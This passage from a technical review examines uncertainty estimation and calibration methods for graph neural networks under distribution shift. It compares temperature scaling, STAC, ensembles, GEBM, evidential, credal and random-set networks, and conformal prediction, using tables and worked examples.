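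Entropy becomes worse at finding errors if the graph gains nodes of a new class that the network labels with more confidence than any familiar node. All of these predictions are wrong, but entropy ranks them as the safest in the graph. With 22 such nodes, about 2% of the total, the AUROC of entropy drops to 0.60, which the perfect novelty score matches. With more than 22, the novelty score is better at finding errors too. The advantage of softmax entropy therefore depends on how many of the errors come from unfamiliar nodes, and on whether the network is less or more confident on those nodes.

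## What recalibration and other uncertainty scores repair

A temperature fitted on familiar nodes makes average confidence roughly match accuracy on those nodes, but it stays fixed when a shift changes the accuracy. In the two-class example with ten neighbours per node, confidence and accuracy both average 0.93 at a homophily of 0.8, so the fitted temperature is 1. When homophily drops to 0.6, accuracy falls to 0.67 and the correct temperature rises to 1/κ, or about 3.6. More labels from the original graph would only make the estimate of 1 more precise. Node-wise methods such as CaGCN and GATS learn from the same kind of labels, and Bahi argues that they fail in the same direction.

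### What a source-fitted temperature still corrects

Such a temperature does remove any calibration error that existed before the shift. Suppose a network starts with slope κ₀ and the shift multiplies it by 0.5. The slope ends at 0.5κ₀ without correction and at 0.5 with a source-fitted temperature. The correction improves calibration if the network was overconfident before the shift. With κ₀ = 0.7, it raises the final slope from 0.35 to 0.5. But GNNs are often underconfident on familiar graphs, and then the correction makes calibration worse. With κ₀ = 1.5, it lowers the final slope from 0.75 to 0.5.

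Bahi's test with feature noise on five real graphs includes both outcomes. The table gives the ECE of each correction.

| Graph | Homophily | None | STAC | Source-fitted temperature | Temperature fitted on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| questions | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| minesweeper | 0.68 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| tolokers | 0.59 | 0.132 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
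| amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 0.085 | 0.432 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| roman-empire | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.022 |

The temperature fitted on source data increased calibration error only on roman-empire, with the initially underconfident network discussed earlier. It reduced the error on the other four graphs, but usually left a good part of it. Fitting the temperature on target labels removes most of the remaining error, but a deployed network doesn't have those labels.

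### Estimating accuracy without labels

STAC, Bahi's label-free method, tries to replace those labels with an estimate of the target accuracy. It makes two estimates and keeps the smaller one:

- the share of target nodes whose confidence exceeds a threshold carried over from the original graph, which the usual rule sets so that the share there equals the accuracy there
- the rate at which repeated runs agree on a node's class when small random changes are made to the features and edges (six to ten runs are enough)

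STAC then picks the one temperature at which average confidence equals the estimate. On simulated graphs with a feature shift, it cut the ECE of a two-layer GCN from 0.203 to 0.100, about halfway to the 0.024 achievable with target labels.

On the real graphs, STAC was worse than no correction in all five cases. For amazon-ratings, it estimated an accuracy of 0.81 when the true value was 0.38. The ECE is always at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so this error of 0.43 meant an ECE of at least 0.43, and the measured value was 0.432. By the same bound, the uncorrected ECE of 0.085 means that the network's average confidence was at most about 0.47 before STAC changed it. The unchanged confidence was therefore a much better estimate of accuracy than either of STAC's estimates.

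The two-class example suggests why the threshold estimate is too high. At a homophily of 0.8, about 93% of nodes lie above the threshold, which matches the accuracy. When homophily drops to 0.6, 83% lie above it, but accuracy is 67%. If the features instead become noisier, with added noise of three times the original variance, the estimate is 92% and the accuracy 81%. The threshold rule relies on confidence falling along with accuracy, which fails under these shifts. Agreement between runs has a similar weakness, because a prediction with a large logit stays the same under small perturbations whether it is right or wrong.

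Labelling a small random sample of target nodes would give a more dependable estimate of accuracy. If the true accuracy is 0.38, an estimate from 200 labels will fall within about 7 percentage points of it in 95% of samples.

### One temperature or many

Bahi proves that a single temperature for the whole graph is optimal under a uniform shift, which gives every node the same slope κ. The node-wise temperatures of HoTS had a lower average ECE than a single temperature, which is compatible with Bahi's proof because node-wise temperatures can help when slopes differ between nodes.

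You can't tell from a low ECE which condition holds. In the earlier example of an uneven shift, predictions made with 88% confidence are right 88% of the time in one half of the graph and 67% in the other. A single temperature can lower the confidence of all these predictions to 78%, their average accuracy. The ECE for this group is then zero, although the network is underconfident by about 11 points in the first half and overconfident by about 11 in the second. The last column of the table is therefore compatible with an uneven shift.

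A single temperature also cannot help find the bad predictions in a two-class problem, because it leaves the ranking of nodes by confidence unchanged. Bahi states this without limiting it to two classes, but with three or more the order can change. For example, a node with logits 2, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.79, and a node with logits 1, 0 and −20 has a confidence of 0.73. A temperature of 2 changes these to 0.58 and 0.62, so the second node ranks higher. Such changes don't necessarily improve the ranking.

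Bahi also tested an uneven shift by adding strong noise to a random half of the nodes. The temperature could vary with each node's degree, its agreement with its neighbours and the stability of its prediction under perturbation. This barely improved the ranking of errors, and a version that used only the logits did about as well. These signals did not identify the affected nodes, which is necessary to correct an uneven shift.

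### Disagreement between predictions

Ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between several networks trained from different random starting weights. Dropout takes less computation, using repeated predictions from a single network with random hidden units switched off. DropEdge removes random edges instead. In each case, the epistemic score is total minus aleatoric uncertainty, as defined at the start.

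The table shows the AUROC of several scores on CoraML in Fuchsgruber and colleagues' seven-shift test. The last three scores are discussed below.

| Score | Left-out classes | Random binary features | Gaussian features | Low homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.897 | 0.599 | 0.317 | 0.713 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.739 | 0.641 | 0.527 | 0.685 |
| DropEdge disagreement | 0.730 | 0.688 | 0.578 | 0.545 |
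| GPN evidence | 0.881 | 0.524 | 0.555 | 0.515 |
| Plain energy | 0.899 | 0.586 | 0.257 | 0.712 |
| GEBM | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.864 | 0.767 |

Disagreement removes the reversal under Gaussian noise but leaves detection close to chance, and it is clearly worse than softmax entropy at finding new classes. Saturation could explain the result under noise. If all the networks become certain of the same class, their disagreement is zero and the noisy node looks familiar. The score rises only when they become certain of different classes. Averaging their probabilities doesn't help either, since the ensemble's aleatoric score still had an AUROC of 0.304 on the noisy nodes.

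Bahi suggests that G-ΔUQ, a method by Trivedi and colleagues, might provide a better signal. It gets varied predictions from a single network by changing the reference point for the features. The method draws a random vector c, the anchor, from a Gaussian fitted to the training features, and gives the network both x − c and x. During training the anchors keep changing, so the network learns to predict from many reference points. At test time it makes one prediction for each of several fixed anchors. If these give a class an average probability μ with standard deviation s, the adjusted confidence is

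μ(1 − s)

An average of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2 becomes 0.72. Other versions apply the anchors to a hidden layer, and the one that applies them last can use an already trained network.

Trivedi and colleagues trained models on graphs built from patches of upright handwritten-digit images, then tested their calibration on images rotated by up to 180 degrees. The ECE rose with the angle for every ordinary architecture. A graph transformer was noticeably worse calibrated than a message-passing network of similar accuracy, and extra information about node positions made little difference. G-ΔUQ lowered the ECE at all angles while keeping accuracy comparable.

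These tests classify whole graphs, so they don't show what happens when familiar and unfamiliar nodes share edges. In a ReLU network, G-ΔUQ's anchor also adds only a fixed offset to features that keep growing as inputs move away from the training data, so its effect on the prediction eventually becomes negligible. The network will then typically give the same class a probability near 1 whichever anchor it uses, so the standard deviation across anchors will be near 0 and the adjustment will do almost nothing.

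### Density and regularised energy

Density-based methods measure distance from the training data directly instead of inferring it from disagreement. In GPN, the Graph Posterior Network described earlier, a node whose features lie in a region with little training data gets few pseudo-counts, whatever class it most resembles. But GPN's AUROC under Gaussian noise was only 0.555, probably because it averages over neighbours. Half of all nodes in this test are noisy, so clean and noisy nodes end up with similar totals. GPN also needs its own training and was less accurate than the GCN, labelling 81.7% of nodes correctly in the feature tests on Coauthor CS, compared with 89.8% for the GCN.

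GEBM, the score that Fuchsgruber and colleagues propose, works with an already trained GNN. It first runs the network with all edges removed, so that the logits z_y depend only on a node's own features. It then adds a penalty for distance to the energy of each class y:

E(x, y) = −z_y(x) − γ ln N_y(x)

Here N_y is a Gaussian density fitted to the network's outputs for the training nodes of class y, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of a Gaussian falls with the square of the distance, while a ReLU network's logits grow at most linearly, so the penalty outweighs the logits at large enough distances.

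The Gaussian term may not outweigh the growth in the logits soon enough. If the largest logit grows by 1 for each unit of distance t and the Gaussian has unit variance, the energy changes by −t + γt²/2. With γ = 0.2, it falls until t = 5 and returns to its starting value only at t = 10, so nodes at moderate distances still look more familiar than the training data. Fuchsgruber and colleagues prove that the regularised energy defines a proper density, but that can't be literally true on CoraML because, as explained earlier, the network ignores most directions in feature space.

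GEBM next computes energy at three scales:

- **Independent energy** uses only the node itself and combines the class energies as in the ordinary energy score.
- **Local energy** first averages each class's energy over the neighbourhood and then combines the classes.
- **Group energy** first combines the classes at each node and then averages the results over the neighbourhood, much as GNNSafe does.

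Local energy detects conflict between neighbours that group energy misses. For example, if we leave out the penalty and average a node with logits 4 and 0 equally with one neighbour that has the same logits, both energies are −4.02. If the neighbour instead has logits 0 and 4, the group energy is still −4.02, because each node is confident on its own. But the averaged logits are 2 and 2, so the local energy rises to −2.69.

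The final score is ln(exp E_I + exp E_L + exp E_G), a soft maximum, so one high energy is enough to flag a node. Group energy adds less to the score than the design suggests. If the averaging weights add up to one, group energy can never exceed local energy, because the log-sum-exp function is convex, so including group energy raises the final score by at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

The benefit is large, though most of it must come from elsewhere. Under Gaussian noise, GEBM's AUROC was 0.864 on CoraML, 0.924 on Amazon Photo and 0.900 on Coauthor CS, while softmax entropy stayed below 0.45 on all three. GEBM also had the best average rank over the seven shifts on every dataset. But GPN detected new classes better on Amazon Photo (0.873 against 0.836), and several scores were better at flagging nodes with low PageRank.

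The results depend heavily on the architecture. Under Gaussian noise on CoraML, GEBM reached 0.765 with a GAT but only 0.536 with a GIN and 0.547 with GraphSAGE. With the GAT, it was worse than plain energy at detecting new classes (0.850 against 0.902). GEBM runs the network without edges, which may partly explain the GIN's low score, since a GIN's weights are trained on sums over whole neighbourhoods. But plain energy, which keeps the edges, did no better with the GIN or GraphSAGE under noise, so GEBM is not the only cause.

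GEBM leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so it repairs detection but not calibration. Fuchsgruber and colleagues also describe a way to change the predictions, which treats exp(−E(x, y)) as a pseudo-count for class y and averages these counts over the neighbours, as GPN does. A node far from the data then contributes almost nothing to its neighbours' predictions. As Gaussian noise increased, this method kept accuracy about as high as GPN's, while the unregularised version's accuracy fell quickly.

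All these averages assume that neighbours are informative about each other. Xu and Markovich (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation on Graphs with Structure Informed Stochastic Partial Differential Equations*, argue that this assumption fails when label informativeness is low. Label informativeness is the share of the uncertainty about a node's label that knowing a neighbour's label removes. It is 0 if neighbours' classes are random and 1 in a two-class graph where every neighbour belongs to the opposite class. Their network adds random noise during message passing, and this noise can be correlated even between distant nodes. Their reasoning has a gap, though, because neighbours' uncertainties can be related even when their labels aren't. For example, two neighbours can both be uncertain because both have corrupted features.

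### What successful detection doesn't show

In October 2026, Meneghini and colleagues questioned whether tests of this kind can validate an epistemic score. They examined evidential networks, which output a distribution over probability vectors, usually a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters act as counts of evidence. The table gives the AUROC of the aleatoric score and then the epistemic score for four of their nine models on PubMed.

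| Model | Left-out classes | Random binary features | Gaussian features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUQ-GCN | 0.717 / 0.591 | 0.613 / 0.554 | 0.858 / 0.945 |
| GPN | 0.730 / 0.769 | 0.593 / 0.638 | 0.560 / 0.642 |
| GPN-LOP | 0.781 / 0.651 | 0.446 / 0.689 | 0.588 / 0.767 |
| S-BGCN-K | 0.627 / 0.500 | 0.679 / 0.288 | 0.001 / 1.000 |

Which type of uncertainty works best depends on both the model and the shift. The epistemic score was best in all nine models for Gaussian noise, but in only three for new classes.

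The most extreme case is S-BGCN-K, which predicts the evidence directly and uses dropout to get several predictions per node. Under Gaussian noise, its epistemic score separates noisy and clean nodes perfectly, while its aleatoric score ranks them almost exactly backwards. Saturation would explain both results. If each dropout run is nearly certain, the average entropy of the runs is lower than for any clean node, and if the runs are certain of different classes, their disagreement is higher. The same epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.288 for binary noise and 0.500 for new classes, so its perfect result is weak evidence of how well it detects other kinds of unfamiliarity.

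Meneghini and colleagues' main objection is that detection tests don't measure whether a score shrinks with more data. A perfect detector of new classes need not have a score that shrinks, because it should keep flagging nodes of a withheld class however many familiar nodes are added to the training set.

Their theory shows what happens in GPN and similar models instead. Let p_c be the true probability of class c at a node, and λ the weight of the penalty that keeps the predicted distribution spread out. For GPN, the training loss is lowest when the Dirichlet parameters are

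α_c = 1 + p_c/λ

In the ideal network, the evidence beyond the initial 1 per class adds up to 1/λ, regardless of the amount of data. With λ = 0.01, that total is equivalent to 100 observations. This setting also distorts the probabilities. With seven classes, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 91/107, or 0.85.

To test this, Meneghini and colleagues used the same random process to generate graphs of increasing size, from 500 to 10,000 nodes. The epistemic uncertainty of GPN, GPN-LOP and CUQ-GNN hardly changed as the graphs grew, and an ordinary ensemble of ten networks showed no consistent decline either. Meneghini and colleagues propose a larger ensemble that also varies the data by training four networks on each of 25 resampled versions of the graph's edges. On one family of random graphs, this ensemble's epistemic uncertainty fell by 94% for GCNs and 61% for GATs.

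The simulated graphs are dense, meaning that each node's number of neighbours grows in proportion to the size of the graph, unlike in citation networks. Density alone can't explain the decline, because ordinary ensembles showed no similar decline on the same graphs. But a score that shrinks with more familiar data may still be poor at flagging unfamiliar nodes, and training 100 networks per graph takes a lot of compute.

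### Intervals and sets of classes

Credal networks replace each class probability with an interval. In *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, the last layer outputs a midpoint and a half-length for each class's logit. The lower limit of a class's probability is computed from its lowest logit and the highest logits of the other classes, and the upper limit from its highest logit and the lowest logits of the others. With two classes, midpoints of 1 and 0 and half-lengths of 0.5, the probability of the first class lies between 0.50 and 0.88, whereas an ordinary softmax of the midpoints would give 0.73. Total uncertainty is the highest entropy of any probability vector within the intervals (here 0.69), and aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest (0.37). Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between them.

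The best version takes the node's representations from all layers as input. In left-out-class tests it reached an AUROC of 0.777 on Chameleon and 0.770 on Squirrel, another heterophilic graph of Wikipedia pages, compared with 0.740 and 0.591 for ordinary ensembles. On the homophilic Coauthors graph it scored 0.866, well below the ensemble's 0.953. A version that uses only the last layer scored within about two points of the best version on all four heterophilic graphs, so most of the gain on those graphs comes from the intervals.

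These figures take the better of two scores for each graph. On Chameleon and Squirrel that was epistemic uncertainty, but on the patent citation graph it was aleatoric uncertainty, which scored 0.708 against 0.601 for epistemic. A user without labelled examples of unfamiliar nodes would not know which to choose. The intervals also provide no protection far from the data if their midpoints move apart faster than their half-lengths grow.

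*Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* assigns probability to sets of classes as well as single classes. Suppose a paper gets 0.3 for physics, 0.1 for chemistry and 0.6 for the set {physics, chemistry}. The network splits the 0.6 equally, which gives a confidence of 0.6 in physics. The probability of physics could lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, and the width of this range, 0.6, is the epistemic score. Assigning 0.6 to physics and 0.4 to chemistry would give the same confidence but a width of zero. In principle, the width therefore distinguishes a known ambiguity from missing evidence.

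The training loss does not train the network to make this distinction. The target for each set of classes is 1 if the set contains the correct class and 0 otherwise, and the loss is lowest when each output equals the true probability that the set contains that class. These outputs are consistent with ordinary class probabilities, so all the probability goes to single classes and every width is zero. Any remaining width comes from imperfect fitting, and nothing in the loss makes it larger for unfamiliar nodes. On seven of nine graphs, width and entropy had AUROCs within one point of each other.

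Random-set networks scored 0.696 on roman-empire and 0.842 on Chameleon, within two points of the best method, a variant of the credal network. But CaGCN, which only recalibrates the logits, beat random-set networks on Coauthors (0.964 against 0.857) and Reddit2 (0.911 against 0.674).

They also failed under the most severe shift. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* trained networks on road scenes from the ROAD driving dataset and treated objects from another driving dataset, nuScenes, as unfamiliar. The entropy of an ordinary softmax network had an AUROC of 0.001, while the random-set network reached 0.053 with entropy and 0.083 with width. The paper calls this partial robustness, but a score with an AUROC of 0.053 still ranks the unfamiliar object as the more familiar one in about 95% of comparisons. The two datasets describe objects with different numbers of features, 37 and 10, so the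 network may have received inputs on a very different scale from those in training.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee instead of a better score. It outputs a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the network's confidence is badly calibrated. Akansha (2024), in *Conditional Shift-Robust Conformal Prediction for Graph Neural Network*, uses a version that works as follows:

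1. For each node in a labelled calibration set, rank the classes from most to least probable and add up their probabilities until the correct class is included. The sum is the node's score.
2. Choose a threshold from the sorted scores. With 99 calibration nodes and a target of 90%, it is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new node, add classes in order of probability until their sum reaches the threshold.

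If the threshold is 0.95, a node with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 gets a set of two classes. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the calibration nodes and the new node is equally likely. The new node's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Edges between nodes don't necessarily violate exchangeability, as long as the network treats calibration and test nodes alike.

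The guarantee is an average over nodes. Coverage of 90% could mean 98% for four fifths of the nodes and 58% for the rest.

A shift after calibration breaks exchangeability because the new nodes tend to have higher scores than the calibration nodes. In the two-class example, a threshold on the logit that gives 95% coverage at a homophily of 0.8 gives only 73% at 0.6. The share of nodes whose set contains both classes rises only from 4% to 11%, so the increase in set size is a weak sign that more than a quarter of all sets now miss the correct class.

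Akansha examines a different case, in which the network trains on a biased sample but the calibration and test nodes both come from the whole graph. Because the shift lies between training and calibration, the coverage guarantee holds however poor the network is, though a poor network needs larger prediction sets. Akansha's method adds a training penalty that reduces the effect of the biased sample on the representations. It raised accuracy by up to 12% and reduced the size of the sets by up to 48%. These results don't show that coverage holds when the shift occurs after calibration.

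Other methods address that case under additional conditions. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration nodes that resemble the target data. It requires an estimate of how the frequency of each kind of input has changed, and it assumes that the link between inputs and labels stays the same. A drop in homophily changes that link, as the two-class example showed. Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the threshold over time to keep long-run coverage near its target, which requires the correct labels to become available after the predictions.

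Recalibrating the threshold with a random sample of labelled target nodes restores the coverage guarantee, even if the sample is small. But the prediction sets can contain only training classes. If 10% of the target nodes belong to new classes, coverage can't exceed 90%, even when every set contains all the training classes.
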